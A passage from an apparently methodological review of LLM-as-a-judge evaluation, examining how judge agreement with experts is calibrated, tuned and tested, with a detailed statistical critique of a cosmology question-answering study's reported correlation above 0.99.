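Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Rubric*, built a flexible map for conversations between users and automated IT assistants. The rubric has nine multiple-choice questions. Eight ask about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The judge, GPT-3.5, returns a probability for each possible answer to each question. These probabilities form a list of numbers, x, which a small neural network uses to predict how a particular annotator, a, would answer question i:

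z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

p = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂])

The notation [1; x] means the list x with a 1 in front, which lets the network add a constant. The function σ bends the values so that the network can learn relationships that aren't straight lines, and softmax turns the final values into probabilities that add up to 1. The weights W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ are the same for all annotators. Weights with a superscript a adjust these shared weights for a single annotator, so the network can learn that one annotator rarely gives a 4 or that another cares more about citations. The predicted score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

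For training, 24 annotators supplied 741 sets of marks on 250 synthetic conversations. The network first learned to predict the answers to all nine questions, then trained further on satisfaction alone. For the main test, 13 of the same annotators had 223 real conversations and marked them. The table gives the satisfaction results for those conversations, with error measured as root-mean-square error (RMSE), which resembles MAE but gives large errors more weight.

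| Method | RMSE | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own satisfaction score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Always predict the training average | 0.82 | undefined |
| Network with the satisfaction question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network with all nine questions, no annotator weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Full network | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The judge's own score was worse than guessing the same value every time, and recalibrating that score alone barely beat the guess. Most of the improvement came from the eight specific questions and the annotators' individual weights. A function with several inputs can change how answers rank, which rescaling a single score cannot do.

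However, the error and the correlation are hard to reconcile. On the synthetic conversations, the full network had an RMSE of 0.396 and an r of 0.401, while a constant guess had an RMSE of 0.82. At that r, predictions can account for at most 16 per cent of the variance in the marks, so the RMSE should be at least 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues put the share at about three quarters. The RMSE and r could both be right if they calculated r separately for each annotator and averaged the results. The low error would then come largely from adjusting for how generous each annotator is, and r would be the better guide to whether the network can tell good conversations from bad ones.

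The individual weights don't help with an expert who has not marked anything yet. The real conversations also came from three of the five systems that produced the training data, so the test did not include a new system. If a developer only needs the average score of each system, other methods can correct that average without changing any single mark.

### Replacing expert marks with synthetic ones

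Many scientific projects cannot afford several hundred expert marks. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, tested whether language models could produce marked answers for tuning. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a few expert-marked answers in a given score range, and it wrote new ones intended to earn a score in that range. Another model, o4-mini, then scored the new answers. The researchers kept only those whose score matched the intended one, and an expert then looked over the set. This filter probably removed many borderline answers, where a judge most needs guidance.

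The study compared five methods. The single-rubric method puts the experts' own rubric in one prompt. Metaprompting has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail. The list-of-items method checks each required element in a separate call and adds up the results. Criteria decomposition splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, with the weights fitted to 85 synthetic answers. The fifth method uses DSPy, a program that searches for the prompt with the lowest error on synthetic answers.

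Apart from the examples shown to GPT-4.1, the expert marks were used only for testing. They covered 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and 596 replies to harmful requests. The table shows the MAE for GPT-4.1 as a fraction of each scale. A dash means the study gives no result.

| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
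|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The plain rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. Taking one item at a time sometimes helped weaker judges, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

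Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimized prompts overfitted the synthetic answers, that is, suited those answers but not real ones. Some of the results point to a simpler fault. On the DNA task, four of the five judges had the same error with the DSPy prompt, 0.188, and the same standard error when compared with a baseline. This would be very unlikely if they had marked the attempts individually. The prompt may have made all four return the same fixed score, or the software may have misread their output.

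The study therefore provides little evidence about tuning on real expert marks. But it shows that an elaborate procedure can leave a judge performing worse than it would with the experts' original rubric, and that the developer needs some real marks to notice the problem.

### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning trains the model to give marks closer to the experts'. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 3,900 marked examples from their two exams. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

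Before training, five small open models were significantly worse than a human grader. Afterwards they were as good or better on both exams. Training also made them almost insensitive to harsh instructions, with a strict preamble changing the average error by at most 0.32 marks. These results are for exams that also supplied the training examples. Models trained on one exam also improved on the other, which is better evidence that they learned something general about marking.

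A fine-tuned judge can quickly become outdated. *Prometheus 2* (2024), which describes the model family that Asai and colleagues used, reports an r of 0.555 with human scores on FLASK, a general test set. The previous version scored 0.449, and GPT-4 scored 0.679 with no special training as a judge. By the time of Dev and colleagues' study, the gap was large. A Prometheus model had an error of 0.286 on the school essays, while general models with the plain rubric had errors of 0.119 to 0.136. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the older model on which Prometheus was built. A developer who moves to a newer base model has to repeat the training, so the expert marks are worth keeping.

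It is also possible to fine-tune a judge without human marks, as the developers of YESciEval did for scientific answers.

### Keeping tuning marks and test marks apart

A judge with all the expert marks in its prompt could copy them and agree perfectly with the experts. Less obvious forms of tuning also inflate agreement, though to a smaller degree, so developers should report agreement only on marks they didn't use for tuning.

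Test answers chosen at random can be too similar to the tuning answers to test the judge fairly. Suppose nine systems each answer 100 questions, and experts mark all 900 answers. If a random half is held out for testing, almost every test answer will share its question with some of the tuning answers. A rubric revised after reading four answers to a question already reflects what the experts wanted from the fifth. Answers from one system may also share a style or a typical mistake that the judge has been tuned to handle.

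The developer should therefore set aside whole questions and whole systems. With 40 questions and three systems held out, the 900 marks divide like this:

| | Six tuning systems | Three held-out systems |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tuning questions | 360 marks for tuning | 180 marks: new systems, familiar questions |
| 40 held-out questions | 240 marks: familiar systems, new questions | 120 marks: new systems, new questions |

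The right test depends on how the judge will be used. A benchmark with fixed questions will apply its judge to new systems, so the 180 marks in the top right are the relevant test. If both the systems and the questions will be new, the judge should be tested on the 120 marks in the bottom right. Dinh and colleagues' examples from the same question fit the first case, because they test how well a judge marks another system's answer to a question for which experts have already marked an answer.

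Three held-out systems are too few for a system-level correlation. The developer can instead hold out each system in turn, tune the judge on the others, and score the one left out. Every system then gets its score from a judge not tuned on its answers. To test the judge on new questions as well, the developer must leave some questions out of the tuning in each round.

Hashemi and colleagues followed a similar procedure on their synthetic data. Up to three annotators had marked each conversation, so they kept all the marks for one conversation in the same group. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating which group they tested on. They chose the network's size and the length of training by splitting the four training groups again, so the fifth group had no influence on those choices.

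### Why the best of many prompts looks better than it is

Choosing a prompt is a form of tuning, even though it doesn't change the model. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 100 answers marked by experts, and each prompt would agree with the experts 80 per cent of the time in the long run. With 100 answers, each prompt's score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent on average, but its expected agreement on new answers is still 80 per cent.

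In practice the errors are not independent, because all the prompts are tested on the same answers. If half of the variance in the errors is shared by all 20 prompts, the best prompt will score about 85 per cent.

Choosing the prompt with the highest correlation especially inflates system-level results, because they rest on so few data points. If 20 prompts each have a true r of 0.95 and each is measured on nine systems, the best prompt would typically show an r of about 0.98. This estimate uses the Fisher transformation and assumes that the prompts share half of their error variance.

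Dinh and colleagues' headline correlation of 0.948 is the highest of 42, from three judges with 14 set-ups each. GPT-4V's 14 exam-level correlations range from 0.886 to 0.948 and average 0.911. The set-up that did best on single text-only questions had the second-lowest exam-level correlation, 0.888. This suggests that much of the variation between set-ups is noise, and that 0.91 is a safer estimate than 0.948 of how GPT-4V would do on similar exams.

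Habibullah and colleagues saw the same effect. Some prompt variants tested on only the first 100 students appeared to beat their best judge, which they attributed to the small sample. The best judge was itself chosen from 171 configurations. However, its error was 1.64 marks, with a confidence interval extending up to 1.79, while human graders differed by 2.61 marks, so selection is unlikely to explain the judge's advantage.

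To keep tuning from inflating the reported agreement, a developer can choose the judge's prompt using one set of expert marks and report its agreement with another. If there are too few marks to divide, the developer can report how many prompts they tried and the full range of results. A developer who checks the test marks after every prompt change, and keeps the changes that raise the score, is tuning the judge on those marks too.

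## What lies behind a correlation above 0.99 in cosmology question answering?

Xu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation above 0.99 between their two LLM judges and a cosmologist who marked the same answers from nine systems. The correlation is calculated correctly, but two very weak systems produce most of it. Among the other seven, it falls to 0.90 for one judge and 0.84 for the other, and neither judge ranks the best five in the same order as the cosmologist does.

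### The questions and the nine systems

Xu and colleagues wanted to choose a question-answering component for cmbagent, their multi-agent system for astrophysics research. They wrote 105 questions with reference answers and published them as *CosmoPaperQA*. The questions come from five papers: the Planck satellite's 2018 results on cosmological parameters, two papers on machine learning with the CAMELS galaxy simulations, a measurement of the local Hubble constant, and recent results from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope.

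One question is how much the beam window functions, which describe how a telescope blurs the sky, affected Planck's 2018 spectra. The reference answer is about 0.1 per cent at one angular scale. Few cosmologists would know that figure without opening the paper, and a language model is unlikely to produce it without access to the paper.

A software framework called SciRag runs the nine systems on these questions. Seven of them retrieve passages from the five papers before they answer:

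- OpenAI and OpenAIPDF use OpenAI's file search and GPT-4.1. OpenAI works from text extracted from the papers, and OpenAIPDF from the original PDF files.
- VertexAI uses Google's retrieval service and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- HybridGemGem and HybridOAIGem also write their answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but search a separate database. They differ in whether a Google or an OpenAI model indexes the text.
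- PaperQA2 is an existing tool for questions about scientific literature, here running on GPT-4.1. Modified PaperQA2 has instructions to answer in a sentence or two, and it retrieves fewer passages.

The other two systems do not have the papers. The Gemini baseline answers from memory, and Perplexity searches the web.

Boris Bolliet, a cosmologist who co-led the study and helped design the marking criteria, marked all 945 answers correct or incorrect. Two LLM judges, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (the "OpenAI judge" and "Gemini judge" below), then marked the same answers with access to the reference answers. Xu and colleagues used models from two companies because a judge may favour answers from its own family of models, and nearly all the systems ran on OpenAI or Google models.

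### What "calibrated" means in this study

Xu and colleagues describe no procedure for calibrating their judges, but their appendices mention that they gave the judges a two-value scale like the expert's and tried different prompts. They report that asking a judge to explain its reasoning "typically" improved its agreement with the expert, but they give no figures and don't say how many prompts they tried. The differences between the judges' scores and the expert's remain in the results, so they did not convert the judges' scores to the expert's scale. "Calibrated" therefore seems to mean that they used the expert's marks to help choose a prompt.

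The paper does not mention holding out any expert marks. The correlation covers all nine systems and all 105 questions, so the prompt was probably chosen and tested on the same answers. This overlap matters less because the final prompt contains no expert marks that a judge could copy, and the gap between the weak and strong systems is so wide that almost any sensible prompt would have given a very high correlation.

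The judges' rule also differs from the expert's. Under the expert's criteria, an answer fails if it leaves out any core concept in the reference answer. The judges are instructed to check that the core claims are present, but to give 0 only if the answer contradicts the reference or gets the main concepts wrong. They could well pass an incomplete answer with no errors, which would fail under the expert's criteria.

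Xu and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the experts agreed on individual answers, either as a percentage or as a kappa over the 945 answers. A later paper, *MAASAI* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for analysing astronomical data, does examine this kind of agreement. The judge's scores were often within one point of the astronomers' scores, but agreement beyond chance was weak. The astronomers also agreed poorly with each other, so the weak agreement may not be due to the judge.

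### The scores

Xu and colleagues print all 27 average scores in a bar chart. The table lists them in descending order of the expert's score and gives each judge's difference from the expert in percentage points.

| System | Expert | OpenAI judge | Gemini judge | OpenAI judge minus expert | Gemini judge minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIPDF | 91.4 | 84.8 | 90.5 | −6.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenAI | 89.5 | 80.0 | 88.6 | −9.5 | −0.9 |
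| VertexAI | 86.7 | 78.1 | 85.7 | −8.6 | −1.0 |
| HybridOAIGem | 85.7 | 83.7 | 90.5 | −2.0 | +4.8 |
| HybridGemGem | 84.8 | 80.0 | 85.7 | −4.8 | +0.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 81.9 | 71.4 | 83.7 | −10.5 | +1.8 |
| Modified PaperQA2 | 73.3 | 65.7 | 81.9 | −7.6 | +8.6 |
| Perplexity | 17.1 | 11.4 | 31.4 | −5.7 | +14.3 |
| Gemini baseline | 16.2 | 18.1 | 27.6 | +1.9 | +11.4 |

(No number of correct answers out of 105 gives 83.7 per cent, a score that appears twice. Either one answer is missing from each of those averages, or 83.7 is a slip for 83.8.)

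These numbers give an r of 0.994 between the OpenAI judge and the expert, and 0.995 between the Gemini judge and the expert. Xu and colleagues describe r as above 0.99 across all three sets of scores. This is slightly too high, because the two judges correlate with each other at 0.989.

### Do the judges preserve the ranking?

Xu and colleagues write that both judges preserve the expert's ranking, but this is true only of the broad order. The expert and both judges put the same five systems at the top, followed by PaperQA2, Modified PaperQA2, and then the two systems without the papers.

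The two LLM judges order the top five systems differently from the expert. The expert ranks HybridOAIGem fourth, while the OpenAI judge ranks it second and the Gemini judge has it tied for first. Both judges place it above OpenAI and VertexAI, which the expert ranks higher. The OpenAI judge also places HybridGemGem above VertexAI and the Gemini baseline above Perplexity.

Nine systems form 36 pairs. Relative to the experts, the OpenAI judge reverses four pairs and ties one, for a Kendall's tau-b of 0.76. The Gemini judge reverses two and ties two, for a tau-b of 0.86. Both results are good, but well below what most readers would expect from "r > 0.99".

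### Are the judges' offsets consistent?

A constant offset would not change the ranking and would be easy to correct. Xu and colleagues describe the OpenAI judge's scores as consistently 2 to 8 points below the expert's and the Gemini judge's as 5 to 15 points above.

The OpenAI judge gives eight of the nine systems lower scores than the expert does, by 2.0 to 10.5 points. It scores the ninth, the Gemini baseline, 1.9 points higher. Xu and colleagues recommend using this judge's scores as a safe lower bound on what a system can do, but that bound does not hold for the baseline.

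The description of the Gemini judge is even less accurate. Only the three weakest systems have offsets between 5 and 15 points. The Gemini judge scores the expert's top three systems about one point lower than the expert does. Two of the ranges in the text also seem to confuse the expert's scores with the judge's. Xu and colleagues give the Gemini judge's scores for the two weak systems as 16.2 to 31.4, but 16.2 is the expert's score for the Gemini baseline, which the judge scored at 27.6. They also say the judge's scores for the best systems reach 91.4, which is the expert's figure.

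A lenient judge would produce an offset that shrinks as systems improve, because a better system gives it fewer wrong answers to accept. For example, a judge that accepts 16 per cent of the answers the expert rejects, and rejects 1 per cent of those the expert accepts, would give the Gemini baseline about 29 per cent and OpenAIPDF about 92 per cent. These are close to the Gemini judge's scores of 27.6 and 90.5 per cent.

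The difference in marking rules may also contribute. The three systems that the Gemini judge overrated most were all told to answer in one to three sentences at most, and short answers are more likely to leave something out. But the OpenAI judge had the same judging prompt and was harsher than the expert on two of those three systems, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

The table shows no sign that either judge favoured its own model family. On average, the OpenAI judge scored the four systems that write with GPT-4.1 8.6 points lower than the expert did, and the three retrieval systems that write with Gemini only 5.1 points lower. The Gemini judge scored both groups higher than the expert did by similar amounts, 2.2 and 1.6 points respectively. With so few systems, this is only weak evidence against favouritism.

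Judge and human scores often correlate highly even when the gap between them varies from system to system. In *FindLink* (2026), a study of models that assess connections between scientific findings, a judge and human reviewers scored 12 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Their average scores correlated at r = 0.958 and differed by only 0.35 points on average, but one model, Hunyuan-7B, received 3.48 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge.

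### How two weak systems produce the correlation

The expert's scores fall into two groups. Perplexity and the Gemini baseline average 16.65, and the other seven systems average 84.76. No system scores between 17.1 and 73.3.

The variance of the nine scores splits into a part that comes from the gap between the groups and a part that comes from differences inside them. Measured as squared distances from the overall mean of 69.6, the total is 7,427. For two groups of sizes 2 and 7, the part due to the gap is

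(2 × 7 / 9) × (84.76 − 16.65)² ≈ 7,216

The remaining 211 comes from differences within the groups, nearly all among the seven strong systems. The gap between the groups therefore accounts for about 97 per cent (7,216/7,427) of the variance in the expert's scores.

A hypothetical judge that scores systems only by whether they had the papers would give 20 to both weak systems and 80 to all seven strong ones. The square of its correlation with the expert equals the share of the variance in the expert's scores that lies between the two groups, so r is √0.972, or 0.986. This judge can't distinguish among the seven strong systems, yet its correlation is less than 0.01 below those of the real judges.

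A judge could even rank the seven strong systems in reverse and still reach an r of 0.95. This would happen if it gave the two weak systems the expert's exact scores but assigned the other seven scores in reverse order, so that Modified PaperQA2 got 91.4 and OpenAIPDF got 73.3.

The real judges did much better than that, as the correlations on smaller sets of systems show.

| Systems included | OpenAI judge | Gemini judge |
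|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| The seven with access to the papers | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| The same, without Modified PaperQA2 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The same, without either version of PaperQA2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The lower rows are harder to interpret because a correlation tends to fall when the systems score closer together, even if the judge is just as accurate. With only five systems, a change in one or two answers can also alter the correlation greatly. Even with seven systems, the Fisher interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.99 for the OpenAI judge and from 0.24 to 0.98 for the Gemini judge, so the scores are compatible both with a judge that ranks strong systems very well and with one that barely ranks them.

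Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem earlier. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined automatic scores for systems in a 2019 translation competition in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were far worse than the rest. One automatic score, YiSi-2, had an r of 0.92 with human ratings over all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two outliers. Two other scores, BLEU and ESIM, looked almost equally good with the outliers included (r = 0.97 and 0.99), but without them r fell to 0.81 for BLEU and only to 0.93 for ESIM.

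To avoid choosing outliers by eye, Mathur and colleagues measure each system's distance from the median human score. They divide it by 1.483 times the median of all those distances, and treat any system with a result above 2.5 as an outlier. In the cosmology study the median score is 84.8 and the median distance is 4.7, so the divisor is about 7. Only Perplexity and the Gemini baseline, the two systems without the papers, are outliers, with results of nearly 10. Modified PaperQA2 has a result of 1.6, and the rest are below 1.

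Removing outliers can also raise the correlation. For Gujarati to English, it raised BLEU's r from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored the outlier wrongly. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, since a metric that wrongly scores a terrible system is flawed. The cosmology judges did not make that mistake, and readers need both correlations to see what the judges can do.

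Which figure matters more depends on the choice a developer faces. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the use of LLM judges to evaluate search engines, notes that practitioners usually compare a few strong systems or small variants of one system. Adding systems of very different quality raises the correlation without showing that the judge can make these comparisons. Few developers need a judge to tell them that a system without the papers does badly on questions about their details.

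### Can 105 questions separate the best systems?

The expert's own ranking of the top systems is uncertain too, because it depends on which questions the study happened to include. If a system would answer a proportion p of all such questions correctly, its score on n questions has a standard error of

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

With p = 0.86 and n = 105, the standard error is 0.034, or 3.4 points. A 95 per cent interval extends about 6.6 points either way, from roughly 79 to 93. That range includes the expert's scores for six of the seven strong systems.

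Overlapping intervals do not settle whether two systems differ, however, because the systems answered the same questions. If a question is hard, both are likely to fail it, and this shared luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, the variance of the difference gets smaller as the two systems' results become more strongly correlated:

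Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

It recommends paired comparisons generally, since they give a more precise answer from the same data.

For answers marked right or wrong, the usual paired test is McNemar's. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) uses its exact version to compare two language models. The test ignores questions that both systems got right or both got wrong, and counts how many of the rest each system got right. If the systems were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that got such a question right.

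The expert accepted 96 answers from OpenAIPDF and 89 from HybridGemGem, a difference of seven. The averages do not show how many questions only one system answered acceptably. In the case most favourable to OpenAIPDF, there were seven such questions and it answered all of them. A split this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. If the split was ten to three, the difference is still seven but the probability is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

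By the same reasoning, no two systems whose totals differ by five or fewer can pass the test, because even winning five questions and losing none gives a p-value of 0.06. Of the 21 pairs among the seven strong systems, 11 are that close. Within the top five, only two of the ten pairs could pass: OpenAIPDF against each hybrid. The expert's marks can't establish that OpenAIPDF beats VertexAI, which it leads by exactly five questions, or that VertexAI beats either hybrid.

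Testing many pairs also produces some false positives. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models whose scores spanned 5.3 points on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before a correction for multiple tests, and three did afterwards. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs. Under that correction, two cosmology systems would need totals at least ten apart to differ significantly. At most six of the 21 pairs could pass, and five of those involve Modified PaperQA2.

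The uncertainty may be larger than 3.4 points because all 105 questions come from five papers, and a system that retrieves badly from one paper may fail many of the questions about it. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, ignoring such clusters made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 on average. Five papers are too few to estimate the factor here, so 3.4 points is best treated as a minimum when applying the scores to other cosmology papers.

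Whenever a judge ranked two systems in the opposite order from the expert, the expert's totals for those systems differed by four questions or fewer. Those differences are too small to establish which system is better, so the reversals do not show that the judges would choose the worse system in the long run. The judges did mark those systems' answers differently from the expert, and sampling of questions cannot explain that, because both judges and the expert marked the same answers.

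### Which conclusions survive?

Xu and colleagues publish most of what a reader needs to check their work. They print the judges' prompt and every system's three scores, discuss the offsets, and have made the questions and the expert's marks public. Few groups collect as many as 945 expert marks. Their evidence supports using the judges to make coarse choices among retrieval set-ups, a narrower use than the "robust proxy for human evaluation" they describe.

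| Conclusion | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Systems need access to the papers to answer these questions | Holds. The gap between the two groups is at least 47 points with any of the three markers. |
| Perplexity has essentially no advantage over the Gemini baseline | Holds for the expert, who separates them by one question. The judges disagree about which is better. |
| OpenAI's set-up is the best | Plausible. OpenAIPDF is first or joint first with all three markers, but its lead over the next few systems is within sampling error. |
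| PaperQA2 is 4.8 to 9.5 points behind the commercial systems | All three markers agree on the order. The 4.8-point gap to VertexAI could be chance. |
| The judges preserve the expert's ranking | Holds for the broad groups, not within the top five. |
| Each judge has a consistent offset | Fails for the Gemini judge. The OpenAI judge is usually too strict, by varying amounts. |
| The judges are a robust proxy for human evaluation | Supported for sorting strong systems from weak ones. Untested for single answers. |

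Short answers are unlikely to explain much of the gap between the groups, because Modified PaperQA2 scored 73.3 with a length limit at least as tight as those of the two weak systems.

Xu and colleagues also propose using the judges on thousands of questions. With 2,000 questions, the sampling error would fall to about 0.8 points, but any uneven offsets would remain as large as before. The OpenAI judge scored OpenAI 9.5 points too low and HybridOAIGem only 2.0 points too low. If that difference persisted on a larger set, the judge would rank HybridOAIGem above OpenAI with high statistical confidence, even if experts consistently preferred OpenAI.

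An error of this kind could be expensive. According to Xu and colleagues, a HybridOAIGem query costs nearly nine times as much as a VertexAI query. The expert accepted one more answer from VertexAI than from HybridOAIGem, so a developer relying on the expert would have little reason to pay more. The OpenAI judge scores HybridOAIGem 5.6 points higher, which might well seem worth the money.

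## Does agreement on systems mean agreement on single answers?

A judge can rank systems much as experts would and still be wrong about many single answers, because averaging over many answers removes most of the errors it makes on each one. Dinh and colleagues' judge reached a correlation of 0.948 on whole exams but only about 0.7 on single questions.

### Why averaging raises the correlation

Suppose each system has a true average quality, θ. On any one answer, the judge's score x and the expert's score y both depart from it:

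x = θ + u

y = θ + v

The terms u and v cover everything that moves a single mark away from the system's average, such as a misread formula or a harsh reading of a vague sentence. Let T be the variance of θ across systems, and let u and v each have variance E. If u and v are independent, the correlation on single answers is

r₁ = T / (T + E)

When each system answers n questions, the errors partly cancel and their variance falls to E/n. The differences between systems stay as large as before. The correlation between the averages is therefore

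rₙ = T / (T + E/n) = n r₁ / [1 + (n − 1) r₁]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

| Correlation on single answers | Averages over 10 questions | Averages over 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.10 on single answers is almost useless for scoring them, yet its correlation reaches 0.92 when scores are averaged over 100 questions. Such a judge does rank the systems well, but mostly because of the number of questions.

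Averaging over questions does not remove errors that recur for the same system. If a judge gives extra points for a confident tone, a system that writes confidently will gain points on nearly all its answers. Suppose the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the judge's offsets for each system have a standard deviation of 2 points. Even with unlimited questions, the correlation between the judge's averages and the true ones levels off at 8/√(8² + 2²), or 0.97. Among similar systems whose true averages have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it levels off at 0.71.

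Errors that recur for the same question do much less harm to a ranking than to individual marks. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on non-scientific questions about regional facts from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Llama 3.3 70B marked each answer correct or incorrect using a reference answer. On text questions, its correlation with human marks was 0.95 for systems and 0.79 for single answers. It tended to misjudge answers to the same questions, including some about the singer Karel Gott, whichever model had written them. If a judge wrongly rejects every system's correct answer about Gott, all those marks are wrong, but the systems' averages fall equally and the ranking stays the same.

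Most of the reference answers in that test were names or short phrases, which are easy to compare. Results on harder material vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* collected score-level correlations between judges and experts from 13 studies and found a range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested an LLM judge on AI agents' plans for scientific experiments. The judge and two experts scored how well each plan would discriminate between hypotheses. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.727, while the judge's correlated with theirs at 0.407 and 0.535. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. At the level of whole models, even the correlation between the two experts was too uncertain to be informative, with a confidence interval from −0.264 to 0.913.

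### When system averages are enough

A developer choosing between systems needs to know which is better on average, and noisy marks can be enough to determine that. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) provide evidence for this in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*. They collected answers from 28 systems to patients' questions about 100 hospital stays. Each system received an excerpt from the hospital record and had to answer in 75 words or fewer. Three medical students marked each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the record, and used general medical knowledge properly.

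The three students all gave the same mark only 40.2 per cent of the time when judging whether an answer addressed the question fully, partly or not at all. Yet a ranking of the systems based on one mark per answer was almost the same as a ranking based on all three (Kendall's tau = 0.96). The single marks were also part of the full set, which raises tau somewhat, but the result still shows that a ranking based on 100 cases can change little despite a lot of noise in the individual marks.

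The automatic scores in this study were measures of text similarity, not LLM judges. The best of them for the first criterion, BERTScore, compared each answer with one written by a clinician, and its ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.56 with the students' ranking. If there were no ties, about 78 per cent of the pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. That is useful for a first selection, and clinicians had to write only 100 reference answers, whereas the students gave 8,400 marks for this criterion. But more than a fifth of the pairs were in the opposite order, so the abstract's statement that the rankings "closely matched human ratings" is too strong.

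Soni and Demner-Fushman recommend using such scores to compare systems and reserving expert review for ambiguous or risky answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which covers judges of search results, recommends checking agreement on individual labels even when the aim is to rank systems. A judge may rank today's systems correctly for reasons that will not hold for later ones.

### Long reports on computer science

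Hwang and colleagues compared system-level and answer-level agreement for the same judge on scientific questions. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer science questions from real users, half for development and half for testing. Systems answer with long reports that cite papers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them:

- **Answer recall** is the share of the rubric's required points that the report covers. Language models write the rubrics. Experts who compared them with human-written rubrics and with another set of model-written ones preferred them in 70 per cent of comparisons.
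- **Answer relevance** is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they accompany.
- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The six systems in the study were Elicit, OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity, Storm, and two versions of ScholarQA from the Allen Institute for AI, where Hwang and colleagues work. Their five experts marked reports in three settings.

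In the first, the questions were assigned at random, and the 200 rankings by overall preference yield 600 pairs of reports. In the second, four experts each took five questions near their own field, which yields 60 pairs. In the third, all five experts wrote five questions each on a topic they knew intimately, which yields 75 pairs.

In the second and third settings, the experts also assessed the reports on the judge's four criteria before ranking them. They flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This doubled the time per set of three reports to about 90 minutes.

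Hwang and colleagues compared the judge with the experts by turning its scores into preferences between pairs of reports. They counted small score differences as ties and chose the threshold so that the judge had about as many ties as the experts. The results below come from the first setting.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| System-level tau-b, all six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
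| System-level tau-b, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Answer-level tau-b | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Answer-level agreement | 51.6% | 62.4% |

The judge ranked Elicit second and the experts ranked it fifth. In the final rankings, the judge and the experts order 4 of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those pairs include Elicit. (This gives a tau of 0.47, not 0.40. Hwang and colleagues may have averaged separate results for the development and test questions.)

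They suggest that they put Elicit at a disadvantage by converting all reports to the same layout. That may be true, but leaving out the system on which a judge and experts disagree most is bound to raise the correlation. A developer who relied on this judge would have chosen the system the experts ranked fifth over three that the experts preferred. The correlation of 1.00 also covers only ten pairs of systems, and was calculated after removing both Elicit and every report comparison on which the experts disagreed.

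The weak answer-level agreement is partly due to the experts, who agreed with each other on only 55.0 per cent of pairs, not much higher than the judge's 51.6 per cent. But even where both experts gave the same verdict, the judge gave a different one 37.6 per cent of the time, so disagreement between the experts can't be the whole explanation.

Replacing the judge made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on 51.5 to 57.1 per cent of pairs. All four date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

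### Results for each criterion

The next table shows how often the judge's scores agreed with the experts in the second and third settings, with tau-b in brackets. "Near" means experts marked questions near their field, and "deep" means they marked their own questions. The first two result columns compare each score with the experts' overall preferences, and the last two with their assessment of the same criterion.

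| Judge's score | Preference, near | Preference, deep | Same criterion, near | Same criterion, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% (0.50) | 57.3% (0.25) | 66.7% (0.42) | 58.7% (0.33) |
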